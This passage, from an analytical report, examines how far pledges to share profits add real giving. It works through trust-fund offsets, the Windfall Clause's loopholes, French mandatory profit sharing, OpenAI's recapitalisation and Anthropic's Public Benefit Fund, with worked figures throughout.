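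The size of these estimates is a reason to doubt them. An extra dollar of surplus could plausibly lead Congress to spend a dollar, but it is hard to see why Congress would spend $2.76. *Do Social Security Surpluses Pay Down Publicly Held Debt?* (Mariger, 2008), written at the US Treasury, repeated the analysis with slightly different methods and data up to 2006 and got about $3.65. Mariger took this as a sign that something else was pushing up both Social Security surpluses and other deficits. When he removed the long-term trends from the calculation for the years after 1969, the offset disappeared.

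Mariger then tested the method on artificial budget figures he had created, in which the government spent essentially all of every Social Security surplus. A reliable method should have found an offset of about a dollar for each dollar of surplus. The standard calculation instead suggested that surpluses reduced other deficits, the opposite of the truth. It pointed in the right direction only after he removed all the variables that played no part in the artificial data. He concluded that the budget data are "essentially silent" on whether the government saved the surpluses.

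This criticism also applies to the change after 1970, because both periods are short and many other things changed in the US economy and in federal budgets around that time. Mariger still thought, based on the record of budget politics, that there was a substantial probability that larger deficits elsewhere had offset much of the surpluses.

Comparisons with other governments give some support to the idea that accounting matters. Nataraj and Shoven cite work by Bosworth and Burtless, who found at least a partial offset in other rich countries that use unified budgets, but none for the pension funds that US states run for their employees, possibly because states account for those funds separately from the rest of the budget. Canada also keeps its national pension fund separate from government finances, and changing the fund's governing law requires broad agreement between the federal government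 and the provinces. These safeguards make it hard to take money from the fund, but they don't prevent the government from borrowing more for other purposes.

The trust fund still has legal value to retirees because Social Security can cash in its bonds when payroll taxes fall short and keep paying full benefits for longer. But the Treasury must raise taxes, borrow or cut other spending to redeem them. If the surpluses led to larger deficits elsewhere, younger workers will pay for the baby boomers' retirement after all, through other taxes instead of the payroll tax.

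### What each arrangement protected

Legal protection worked best for money that stayed in a fund. It was much weaker once the money left the fund, and it did not cover the rest of the government's budget.

| Arrangement | What it protected | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska Permanent Fund | The principal, through the state constitution | The dividend, which legislators set each year, and the state's other savings |
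| Alaska's rule on public assistance | Poor families' benefits | The cost, which other residents bear through smaller dividends |
| Chad's oil revenue law | The oil money in the London account, while the government needed the World Bank | The fund for future generations, the list of priority sectors and the oil companies' taxes |
| Norway's fund | Savings, through a spending rule that parliament has chosen to keep | The use of withdrawals, about which Norway made no promise |
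| US Social Security trust funds | Retirees' legal claim on the Treasury | Saving by the government as a whole, which may not have risen at all |

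## How can a company keep a profit-sharing promise and give little extra?

Chad escaped its oil revenue law because parliament could rewrite it. A company can't rewrite a contract on its own, but it decides where it books its profit, who owns its shares and what else it gives away. These choices affect how much extra a profit-sharing promise makes it give. The Windfall Clause is a proposed contract in which an AI developer promises in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. It is a useful test case because supporters and critics have argued over its loopholes in detail, and it provides a standard of comparison for OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises.

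### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) tie a company's donation to its yearly pre-tax profit as a share of world output. They treat profit above about 1 percent of world output as a windfall. They found no company in history that had earned that much, and Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06 percent of world output.

The rate rises in bands, like an income tax. The proposal gives the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion.

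| Profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in this band to donate | Profit in this band | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2.412 trillion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | none | $0 |

The company would donate $488.12 billion, just under 10 percent of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates as an illustration, not a final design.

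The money would go to a "distributor", the organisation on the other side of the contract. This could be a fund whose expert managers make grants to the most effective welfare projects, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, or a set of specialist teams that use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals. Governments might cut their own spending in response, as some have done with grants and aid, but a company can also shrink the benefit before anyone receives the money.

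### Profit that escapes the count

A company could try to book its windfall in an affiliate that never signed the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the contract should bind the parent company and count the combined profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever earned, so that moving profit between them wouldn't change what the company owes. They also argue that a company can't lawfully empty its accounts by paying dividends first, because dividends must come out of what remains after its debts. That protection applies only if the clause is legally binding.

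Spending money before it becomes profit is harder to rule out. The schedule gives some protection against pure waste, because in the 20 percent band a company that wasted a dollar to avoid a 20-cent donation would cost its owners 80 cents before tax. But the company could spend that dollar on research that raises later profits, or on higher pay for its managers. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the accounting rules for reinvestment to later work. They suggest basing the donation on the company's market value, which managers can't easily lower without angering shareholders, although the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

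The company could also sell its most valuable AI technology to a company that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the sale price would count as profit. If the clause takes two-thirds of the technology's value either way, shareholders gain nothing from selling it for less than it is worth.

This reply assumes the clause takes the same share of the sale price as of later profits. Under the illustrative schedule, an early sale could avoid the donation entirely. Suppose a project has a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion in 2060 and will otherwise earn nothing. Ignoring the time value of money, a buyer might pay $50 billion for it. Donations begin at $268 billion, so the seller owes nothing if it has no other large profits. If the seller had kept the project, it would have had a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion, an expected donation of $4.9 billion.

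### New shares outside the clause

Investors may prefer companies that have not promised away their profits, which would make it harder for a company to raise money after signing a pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the company could make its donations in shares and sell investors new shares with a better claim on windfall profits.

A former equity analyst pointed out a problem with this in an online discussion of the proposal. Suppose a company with 80 shares promises half its profits and then issues 10 new shares that the promise doesn't cover. The share of profits it must donate falls from 50 percent to 44.4 percent:

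50% × 80 ÷ (80 + 10) = 44.4%

A start-up usually sells new shares many times and also pays staff in shares. If the original shares shrink to 1 percent of the total, the company owes only 0.5 percent of its profits.

The percentage exaggerates the recipients' loss when new shareholders pay a fair price and the company invests their money well. If the 10 new shares raise profits from $80 billion to $90 billion, the donation stays at $40 billion. The recipients lose if the company instead uses the money to buy back old shares. If it issues 10 new shares and retires 10 old ones at the same price, 70 of its 80 shares still carry the promise. The donation falls to 43.75 percent of the unchanged $80 billion profit, or $35 billion. The company could remove the promise entirely by repeating the exchange.

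Paying the recipients in shares doesn't solve this by itself, since a company can issue shares to raise cash or use cash to buy shares back. O'Keefe replied that later feedback favoured creating a special class of shares when the company signs the contract, and holding those shares in trust. They would be worth little at first and rank behind all others. The recipients would own their claim from the start, but the contract would still need terms for how later share issues affect it.

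### Giving and taxes that the clause replaces

A company that pays everything it owes under the clause can still cut its other donations. O'Keefe and colleagues set the 1 percent rate to match what a typical large US company already gives. They wanted companies to get used to small payments before large ones fell due. But a company that earned $2.68 trillion in 2060 and already gave 1 percent of its profits, or $26.8 billion, could cover its whole $24.12 billion obligation by redirecting those gifts.

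As in the budget model, a very large commitment is harder to offset. If the same company earned $5 trillion, cancelling its usual 1 percent would save $50 billion against a new obligation of $488 billion, so donor pass-through would still be about 0.9.

Shareholders may also give less to charity themselves. Suppose a founder owns 20 percent of a company that donates $10 billion. Ignoring tax, the donation costs the founder $2 billion, and if the founder gives $2 billion less to charity in response, donor pass-through is 0.8. Cutting back would be especially easy if shareholders could each direct their part of the company's donation, as one commenter proposed, because they could send it to charities they already supported. Most shareholders probably give away much less than their part of a windfall donation, which limits how much their giving could fall. O'Keefe and colleagues present the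 clause as an addition to individual giving, but the contract would not prevent shareholders from giving less.

The largest substitution could involve taxes. O'Keefe and colleagues tell companies that signing may make governments less likely to tax them heavily or seize their assets. To the extent that the clause replaces a tax, they write, the company gains a better reputation "at no additional cost". The baseline then includes the tax the government would otherwise have collected, so if the $488 billion replaces a tax of the same size, the company gives up nothing extra.

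O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a private contract can't stop a government from taxing a windfall, and that a global tax may be politically impossible. They also expect a national tax to benefit mainly the country that collects it, whereas money paid under the clause could go to people worldwide. People in poor countries could therefore gain even if the company paid no more in total. The paper tentatively recommends that a suitable tax replace the company's obligation, perhaps after an independent body approves. That would protect the company from paying twice, but the contract would then explicitly permit a form of substitution.

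### Products and business costs counted as gifts

An AI company could donate its own products instead of cash. Suppose it gives a charity access to AI models that has a list price of $1 billion but costs the company $200 million to provide. If the contract values the gift at list price, the company meets $1 billion of its obligation by spending $200 million. The charity loses nothing if it would have bought the same access at full price, but it may have preferred to spend most of the money on something else.

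O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting companies give products to the specialist AI teams in their plan, since the teams would need AI systems for their work. A gift would count only if the team had asked for it, which would prevent a company from unloading unwanted products. The contract would still need a rule for pricing the gifts.

Companies can also count ordinary business spending as giving. A programme that trains teachers to use a company's software may help schools and win customers. If the company would have paid for it anyway as marketing, counting it towards the promise adds nothing to what the company gives.

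US tax law now gives companies a reason to relabel payments in the opposite direction, from gift to business expense. According to Bloomberg Government's *New Corporate Charitable Donation Rule Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a new limit on charitable deductions should prompt companies to check whether payments they once classed as gifts could qualify as business expenses. A company might therefore call the same payment a gift in its publicity and a business expense in its tax return.

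### The Treasury's share

When a company deducts a donation, the government bears part of the cost through lower tax revenue. Under a 2025 law, a US corporation can deduct only the part of its charitable gifts that falls between 1 and 10 percent of its taxable income, as Greenberg Traurig's *New Limitations on Charitable Deductions Take Effect in 2026* (2025) explains. It can carry gifts above the 10 percent ceiling forward for up to five years. A company that stays under the ceiling permanently loses the deduction for gifts up to 1 percent of its income.

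Applying these rules to the company with $5 trillion of profit, and assuming that all of it is taxable in the United States at the federal rate of 21 percent, gives:

- gift: $488.12 billion
- not deductible: 1% × $5 trillion = $50 billion
- deductible: $488.12 billion − $50 billion = $438.12 billion
- tax saved: 21% × $438.12 billion = about $92 billion
- cost to the company after tax: about $396 billion

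The Treasury in effect pays 19 percent of the donation. The recipients still get the full $488 billion, so the deduction alone doesn't reduce pass-through. But the US government has $92 billion less to spend, and if it cuts programmes for the people the clause was meant to help, they lose part of their gain.

If the company could deduct the whole payment as a business expense, it would save about $102.5 billion in tax. But once profit passes about $5.1 trillion in this example, the donation exceeds the 10 percent ceiling, and the company can't deduct all of it that year. It could carry the excess forward for five years, but that would help only if later donations fell below the ceiling.

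O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the schedule might need to account for the company's taxes, but they leave this out of their version because it is complex. They also leave open whether a government could tax the windfall without allowing the deduction.

### Who could sue, and what a court could order

The distributor could sue for the money because it would be a party to the contract. If every living person were a beneficiary, people could hold the trustees to account, but they would struggle to organise their own lawsuit against the company. A small number of named recipients would have a stronger reason to pay for a lawsuit. O'Keefe and colleagues add that the company could agree in advance to cover the distributor's legal fees.

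Shareholders might sue to stop the donations. Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, lets directors make reasonable gifts, and its courts have used the 10 percent tax limit as a guide to what is reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signs. If the company had a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060, that cost was about $649 million in 2019, using a discount rate of 10 percent a year. The researchers expect shareholders to have about three years after the signing to sue, so a suit that waits for the windfall would probably come too late.

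A company facing a donation this large could spend heavily on trying to avoid it. In a 2020 critique, later published as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI researcher Jan Leike imagines a company with $11 trillion in profit that would rationally spend up to $10 trillion a year on lawyers to escape the clause. If the drafters had spent $10 million on the contract, the company could outspend them by a million to one. The most unequal spending Leike found in an actual case was below a thousand to one, in McDonald's libel suit against two activists.

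The $10 trillion figure would fit a stricter clause that took all profit above $1 trillion. Under the 2060 schedule, a company with $11 trillion in profit would owe about $1.7 trillion, which is still a strong reason to look for loopholes. One commenter replied that after a certain point more money brings little extra legal advantage and the result depends on the judge and the evidence. That is plausible for a trial, but a company can also spend money arranging its business so that it never owes the donation.

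English law might offer weak protection against such arrangements, according to *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an analysis by a law student who set the project aside in 2023. Courts usually award damages for a broken contract, but not for losses that seem too speculative. If a company sells promising technology years before it earns anything, a judge who doubts that the technology will ever produce a windfall may award the distributor very little. The loss is much easier to prove if the company has already reported the profits and refuses to pay.

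A court can instead order a company to keep its promise (*specific performance*). English courts generally won't do this if damages would be enough, if the promise was a pure gift, or if the order would force the company to break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. A company might therefore profit from breaking its promise. If it owes $488 billion and expects a 90 percent chance of having to pay in full after a lawsuit, its expected payment is $439 billion. Breaking the promise then saves money unless legal fees and damage to its reputation cost more than $49 billion.

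The analysis recommends giving the distributor duties under the contract, so that the promise isn't a pure gift, and letting a panel of experts decide how much the distributor has lost. It also suggests promising shares instead of cash, because English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique. Each remedy has weaknesses. For example, the company would probably push for sceptics on the panel, whose estimates could be too low.

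A companion piece, *England & Wales & Windfalls*, considers whether a duty of good faith could close unforeseen loopholes. O'Keefe and colleagues rely partly on such a duty in American law, but English courts rarely read one into a contract and often interpret duties that are written in narrowly. The piece proposes that the contract open with a statement of its purpose and include both a general duty of good faith and specific duties for situations such as selling or licensing AI systems. For example, the company might have to tell the distributor about a planned sale and its general terms.

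It also recommends prohibitions that apply even without proof of bad faith. One would bar the company from transferring intellectual property in exchange for shares without a day's notice, so that the distributor could ask a court to stop the deal. These terms would make it harder to hide the windfall.

### When would companies join, and would others believe them?

O'Keefe and colleagues expect companies to sign while a windfall still looks unlikely, because the promise then has a low expected cost, but warn that a company will become less willing as a windfall becomes more likely. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give safety as a different reason to join, since sharing the prize could make the race to build advanced AI less dangerous.

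In their model, each company chooses how much to invest in safety, and investing more slows it down. The fastest company wins a prize worth 1, but if it has cut corners, a disaster may leave everyone with nothing. How much companies cut depends on their *enmity*, which measures how bad a rival's victory is for them, from 0 (as good as their own) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). When companies know each other's capabilities, the winner's chance of avoiding disaster is its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1.

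Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.25 and enmity is 0.5, which gives the leader a 50 percent chance of avoiding disaster. If all the companies promise to donate half the prize, and each values a donated dollar at 60 cents, losing becomes less bad because the winner keeps less and the donations benefit everyone. Effective enmity falls to about 0.31, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 80 percent. The donation reduces the value of winning from 1 to 0.8, but the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8).

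The companies would also gain by signing before they knew who was ahead, if they valued the donations enough. With two companies and typical settings for the model, each expects a payoff of about 0.58 without a clause. If both promise to donate the entire prize, neither has a reason to cut corners and disaster becomes impossible, so they are better off if they value a donated dollar at more than about 58 cents. More competitors or higher enmity make the race more dangerous, so companies would sign even if they valued donations less.

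If accounting tricks and reduced giving cut the real donation from half the prize to a quarter, the chance of avoiding disaster in the example would fall from 80 to 60 percent.

Bova and colleagues also find that companies would usually still prefer the clause to no clause after learning who was ahead. They take this as evidence that early promises are credible. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it would be fully safe anyway, since it would give up part of the prize and gain nothing from the clause.

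The model shows that the agreement can be credible during the race, in the sense that companies may want to keep it, but it assumes that the winner pays afterwards. A company that has won safely has already benefited from its competitors' caution and could gain by refusing to pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, but argue that the benefits of a clause give companies a strong incentive to find ways to bind themselves. The model also has the clause take effect only if every competitor signs.

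Who controls the donations matters too. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause would mainly benefit a company's managers, who could direct money that would otherwise have gone to shareholders. A chief executive might then race harder to win control of a vast charitable budget. In the model, winners and losers value the donations equally, so this effect does not appear. O'Keefe and colleagues outline distributors that are meant to be independent of the company, which would answer much of the objection if companies set them up that way.

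### Profit sharing with employees in France

No company has made a windfall donation, so nobody can measure how much a promise to make one adds. There is good evidence on a related promise, to share profits with employees. A company could keep that promise and give employees little extra by lowering their ordinary wages.

Since 1967, French law has required larger companies to share profits under a fixed formula:

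amount shared = ½ × (wages ÷ value added) × (net profit − 5% of shareholders' equity)

Value added is roughly a company's sales minus what it pays for materials and services. A company with €12 million of net profit and €100 million of equity has €7 million of profit above the 5 percent allowance. If wages are half of its value added, it must share a quarter of that €7 million, or €1.75 million.

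The rule originally applied to companies with more than 100 employees, and a 1990 reform lowered the threshold to 50. *The Effects of Mandatory Profit-Sharing on Workers and Firms* (Nimier-David, Sraer and Thesmar, 2023) compares companies that had 55 to 85 employees before the reform with smaller ones that remained exempt and larger ones already covered. Base wages did not fall on average, and workers' total pay rose by about 3.5 percent. Base wages here included bonuses and taxable benefits such as company cars, so employers don't seem to have cut those instead.

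The average combines different results for two groups. Blue-collar workers, clerks, supervisors and skilled technicians kept their wages and received the profit share on top. Managers, engineers and executives received lower base wages than they otherwise would have, so their total pay did not change. Pass-through was therefore close to 1 for the lower-paid workers and close to 0 for the higher-paid ones.

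Nimier-David and colleagues think the most likely reason is that French employers can't easily adjust lower wages. These are constrained by a minimum wage and widespread collective agreements, while pay for managers and engineers is set more individually. The study found little support for another explanation, that workers demanded the same wages as before because profit shares are risky. The shares made their earnings only slightly less predictable.

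Companies also behaved as if the rule cost them money. Before the reform, there were 22 percent more companies with 95 to 99 employees than would be expected without the rule. The excess disappeared once the threshold moved to 50. If companies could have recovered the whole cost through lower wages, they would have had no reason to stay below the threshold, especially since profit shares were exempt from payroll tax. Owners bore 77 percent of the cost, and the government bore the rest through lower corporate tax revenue, much as the US Treasury would with a windfall donation.

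The legal formula probably also helped, because it leaves managers little discretion over the amount and relies on accounts that the tax authority audits, with significant penalties for misreporting. Workers also have a reason to check the figures, since each euro of hidden profit costs them roughly 10 to 15 cents, and some works councils hire accountants to do so. The researchers did not test how much each safeguard contributed. The formula also lets owners keep a basic return before sharing begins, which may be why the researchers found little effect on investment. Research on a Peruvian scheme without that allowance found larger falls in investment and productivity, though other Peruvian rules may have contributed.

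An AI company that promised its engineers a share of profits might well offset it by paying them lower salaries, since French engineers were among the employees who gained nothing from profit-sharing. The company's charitable giving would be even easier to cut, because no minimum wage or collective agreement limits how far it can fall.

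## What have AI companies bound themselves to give?

French companies share profits because a law fixes the amount and workers can check it. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own commitments, so what they owe depends on who holds the money, who can change the terms and who can sue them. OpenAI first gave its nonprofit a claim on extreme profits, then replaced that claim with shares. Anthropic has set shares aside in a subsidiary it still owns.

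### OpenAI's cap on investor returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company that could raise money from investors, kept it under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later ones. The nonprofit would get everything above the caps. If one of the first investors put in $10 million and the investment earned $4 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $3 billion.

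Like the Windfall Clause, the cap would have given the nonprofit little unless profits were enormous. But investors had accepted the cap when they invested, so the nonprofit did not have to rely on anyone's later generosity.

OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, before any investor's returns had come near it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had argued that a cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not when there were many strong competitors. OpenAI also needed money. SoftBank, one of its largest investors, could have reduced its planned investment if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

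Under OpenAI's recapitalisation, investors and employees hold ordinary shares with no limit on their value. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, a stake OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. It will get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

The nonprofit gained in ordinary outcomes but lost in extreme ones. Suppose the limits on all investors' returns added up to $1 trillion. The table leaves out the possible extra shares. It also leaves out any later sale of new shares, which would reduce the Foundation's percentage.

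| Total value of the company | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | about $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

Whether this was a good trade depends on how likely a windfall was. If the company would end up worth either $500 billion or $5 trillion, the cap was worth more on average than the shares when the probability of the larger outcome was above about 4.6 percent. At 10 percent, the cap was worth $400 billion on average and the shares $247 billion, although the shares would have been worth more in the 90 percent of cases where the company ended up at $500 billion.

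The amount OpenAI added to charity is the $130 billion minus the value of the claim the nonprofit already owned on the company. Depending on the odds of a windfall, the recapitalisation could have raised the nonprofit's expected wealth by tens of billions of dollars or reduced it.

OpenAI's main argument for the change was that the nonprofit would now have a direct path to large resources before artificial general intelligence arrived, instead of waiting for investors to reach their limits. Earlier access is an advantage for anyone who needs help during the transition, provided the Foundation spends the money then.

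### What the attorneys general secured

A charity can't simply give away a valuable claim, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to challenge the deal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated for a year and a half. He said the state had won concessions to ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose and put safety first (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). OpenAI also agreed to stay in California.

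Under the agreements with the two states, the Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. A committee of the Foundation's board could still block the release of a model it considered unsafe. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests.

These conditions mainly concern control and safety. They make it harder for OpenAI to take the shares back or weaken the Foundation's authority, but they don't entitle prospective grant recipients to a particular sum by a particular date.

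### The Foundation's spending

When OpenAI announced the recapitalisation, it said the Foundation would commit $25 billion to health, including cures for diseases, and to protection against the risks of AI. It gave no deadline. An early round of grants in December 2025 provided $40.5 million to 208 US nonprofits.

In March 2026 the Foundation said it planned to put at least $1 billion within a year into life sciences, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience and community programmes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). At $1 billion a year, $25 billion would take 25 years to spend.

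A billion dollars is also less than 1 percent of the $130 billion shareholding. US law requires a private foundation to distribute at least 5 percent of its endowment each year, which would be $6.5 billion on a holding of that size. OpenAI's nonprofit has filed its tax returns as a public charity, a category with no such minimum.

The Foundation may have good reasons to start slowly. Most of its wealth is in shares of a company that has not yet gone public, and these are harder to sell than listed stock. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Altman said in September that OpenAI had delayed its plans to list. A new grantmaker also needs staff who can choose good projects. But without a required payout, nobody outside the Foundation can tell whether it is being patient or has decided to keep the shares indefinitely.

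### The same people on both boards

When the recapitalisation took effect, all seven of the company's directors also sat on the Foundation's eight-member board. The eighth member, Zico Kolter, chaired the safety committee. The consumer group Public Citizen objected that the Foundation would behave like a corporate foundation and serve the company's interests. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit still controlled the company and would become richer as the company succeeded.

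The overlap makes donor-side substitution easier, because directors who see both budgets are well placed to notice when a grant from one could replace spending by the other. Suppose OpenAI plans to pay outside researchers $300 million for work on AI safety, and the Foundation then offers $300 million for the same work. If the company then cancels its own payment, the field receives no extra money, even though the grant is legitimate and the researchers do useful work.

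US charity law limits how far the Foundation can serve the company's private interests, and the attorneys general can investigate. A grant that plainly paid OpenAI's bills would be risky, but a grant for widely wanted research that OpenAI might otherwise have funded would be much harder to challenge, because outsiders can't observe what the company had planned. The overlap creates an opportunity for this kind of substitution, but it isn't evidence that any has happened.

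### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic has no separate charity that owns part of the company. It announced its own fund on October 18, 2026, a month before it first sold shares to the public. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board could choose to add 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value.

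Anthropic published its prospectus eight days later, and Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes the passages about the fund. By the time the prospectus was published, Anthropic had contributed 846,840,960 shares to the fund, equal to 5 percent of its "fully diluted" shares on June 30, a count that includes shares people could later receive through options and similar rights. The contributed shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price of $83.

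The prospectus doesn't mention a stockholder vote. Stockholders may still have approved the plan, since a private Delaware company's stockholders can usually consent in writing without a meeting. But the public documents first describe the contribution as needing approval and later as already made by Anthropic, without explaining what happened in between.

The size of the fund's stake also depends on which shares are counted. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about the later prospectus, lists the fund at 6.5 percent of all stock. That figure and the 5 percent figure could describe the same 847 million shares, which are 5 percent of about 16.9 billion and 6.5 percent of about 13 billion. The smaller total may leave out options. The offering then added about 1.1 billion new shares, which, if nothing else changed, reduced the fund's fully diluted stake from 5 percent to about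 4.7 percent. The fund didn't necessarily lose money, since investors paid for the new shares.

### Who controls the shares

Anthropic contributed the shares to a company it owns, and it does not count them as outstanding in its accounts while that subsidiary holds them. Other shareholders have therefore given up nothing yet, and the public has received nothing. A gift occurs only when shares or cash leave both companies.

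Anthropic's board decides all of the fund's allocations and distributions until it approves a governance structure for the fund. The shares "may be transferred or donated to a third party, or otherwise sold". Suppose the fund sells $10 billion of shares. If it gives the cash to retraining programmes, other shareholders bear the cost, because more people now share the company's profits. But the terms that Token Runner quotes do not rule out Anthropic taking the cash out of its subsidiary and spending it on computing, in which case the sale would work like an ordinary share offering.

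Anthropic could come under pressure to do so. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) calculates that about $70.7 billion of the company's contractual commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, fall due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. The fund's shares were worth almost exactly that much at the offering price. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, so it has no immediate need for the fund's money. But Alaska's dividend and Chad's fund for future generations also looked secure until their governments ran short of money.

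The board offers some protection. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a majority of the directors are elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Those directors could refuse to spend the fund on computing. The trustees choose their own successors, so shareholders cannot replace them directly.

The founders control the other seats through a special share with 50.1 percent of the general vote. According to NPR, all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders could together dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over safety. They could use the same power in a dispute over the fund, but all seven founders would have to agree.

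Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose. Delaware law lets shareholders with a large enough holding sue directors who fail to do this, but gives no such right to a displaced worker or a charity hoping for a grant. Even if shareholders did sue, a court could find that the directors had met this duty in a year when the fund paid nothing.

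ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes experts who think the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. This matters for the fund too, because safety research could qualify as a public benefit, and so could a programme that made Claude, Anthropic's AI model, more popular.

### Why Anthropic chose an LLC

Anthropic says it chose an LLC over a charity so that it could switch between forms of giving. It might make large donations to nonprofits or directly pay "specific populations", such as workers affected by AI. It has also promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

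The argument for flexibility has some force. *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*, an Associated Press report (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026), quotes the accounting professor Brian Mittendorf as saying that an LLC can make payments to individuals that a US charity could not. A charity generally must show that its recipients are poor, distressed or otherwise suitable for charitable help. A company that wanted to send cash to everyone in an occupation disrupted by AI might find this restrictive, especially if some of them had savings or working spouses.

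Mittendorf also cautions that payments outside conventional charity fall into a "gray area" because it is less clear how they benefit the public. An LLC has fewer disclosure duties than a foundation, and no law requires it to pay out a minimum each year. At a 5 percent minimum payout, a private foundation with $70 billion would have to distribute $3.5 billion a year, while Anthropic's fund is free to distribute nothing.

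The fund also has no obvious income. Vonk notes that Anthropic doesn't expect to pay dividends in the foreseeable future, so the fund must sell shares or borrow to raise cash, or else give away the shares themselves. The board will therefore have to actively decide to make each payment. The fund's shares have no votes, but they would generally become ordinary voting shares once an unaffiliated recipient held them.

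The AI researcher Gary Marcus responded to the open terms by accusing Anthropic of "playing games" to win public favour while it kept control and resisted disclosure. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but said he would wait for evidence of what the fund did. Mittendorf said the commitment expressed an intention to do things later and was not "an act now", which seems right as a description of the legal position.

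Anthropic has some tax incentive to act on the intention. Pollard and Grantham-Philips report that the company can claim a deduction only once the shares reach a public charity. The deduction favours gifts to charities over direct payments to workers, though such payments best explain why Anthropic needed an LLC.

### When the fund can grow

When Anthropic announced the fund, it hadn't disclosed the value from which it would measure growth. Its prospectus set the starting point at the offering price, which was $83 when Anthropic (2026) closed the sale in November. The board may add up to 2 percent each time the price rises 50 percent above the last milestone:

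- first milestone: $83 × 1.5 = $124.50
- second milestone: $124.50 × 1.5 = $186.75
- third milestone: $186.75 × 1.5 = about $280.13

The shares must close above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and their average price over the ten days before the new shares are issued must also be above it, so a brief jump would not be enough. With about 18 billion fully diluted shares, the first addition could be worth roughly $45 billion.

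Each milestone would only permit Anthropic's board to put more shares into the company's own subsidiary. If the company reached all three and the board added nothing, it would still have kept to the published terms. The arrangement resembles the Windfall Clause's rising rates in that the public's portion can grow with the company, but the Windfall Clause would oblige a company to give more.

Anthropic offers one comparison for what would have happened otherwise. It says that technology companies often give executives larger share awards as the company grows, and that it is directing that equity to the public instead. If Anthropic would have made such awards, how much charity would have received anyway depends on who would have gotten them. If they had gone to founders who kept a promise to give away 80 percent of their shares, charity would have received 80 cents of each dollar anyway, and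 donor pass-through would be only 0.2. If Anthropic would have made no awards, every dollar the fund eventually pays out could be new.

### How much of Anthropic's 20 percent is new?

Anthropic says roughly 20 percent of its shares will go to the public good. That figure combines the fund with two older commitments. The seven founders pledged 80 percent of their shares when they started the company. Employees can also pledge shares, which Anthropic matches, and about half do.

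Anthropic has not published the split, but share counts allow a rough estimate. The founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, according to Sataua's Fortune report, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026). Their 80 percent pledge would cover about 1.35 billion of those shares, or about 8 percent of the fully diluted total in June.

| Commitment | Approximate share of the company | New in October 2026? |
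|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | 8% | No |
| Employee pledges and the company's match | 7%, the remainder | No |
| Public Benefit Fund | 5% | Yes |
| Total | 20% | One quarter |

The older parts may still add a great deal to charity, but they belong in the baseline for judging what the October announcement changed.

The older parts aren't equally firm either. Sataua reports that the prospectus describes the founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, with uncertain timing and recipients. At the offering price, the pledges would be worth about $112 billion, considerably more than the fund. A founder can give away 98 percent of their shares and still keep a role in controlling the company, so they don't have to choose between giving and influence, but they could still change their minds for other reasons.

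The matching programme, by contrast, is already an expense for Anthropic, which recorded $541 million for it in 2025, about 4 percent of its operating expenses. The company has also committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on the economy.

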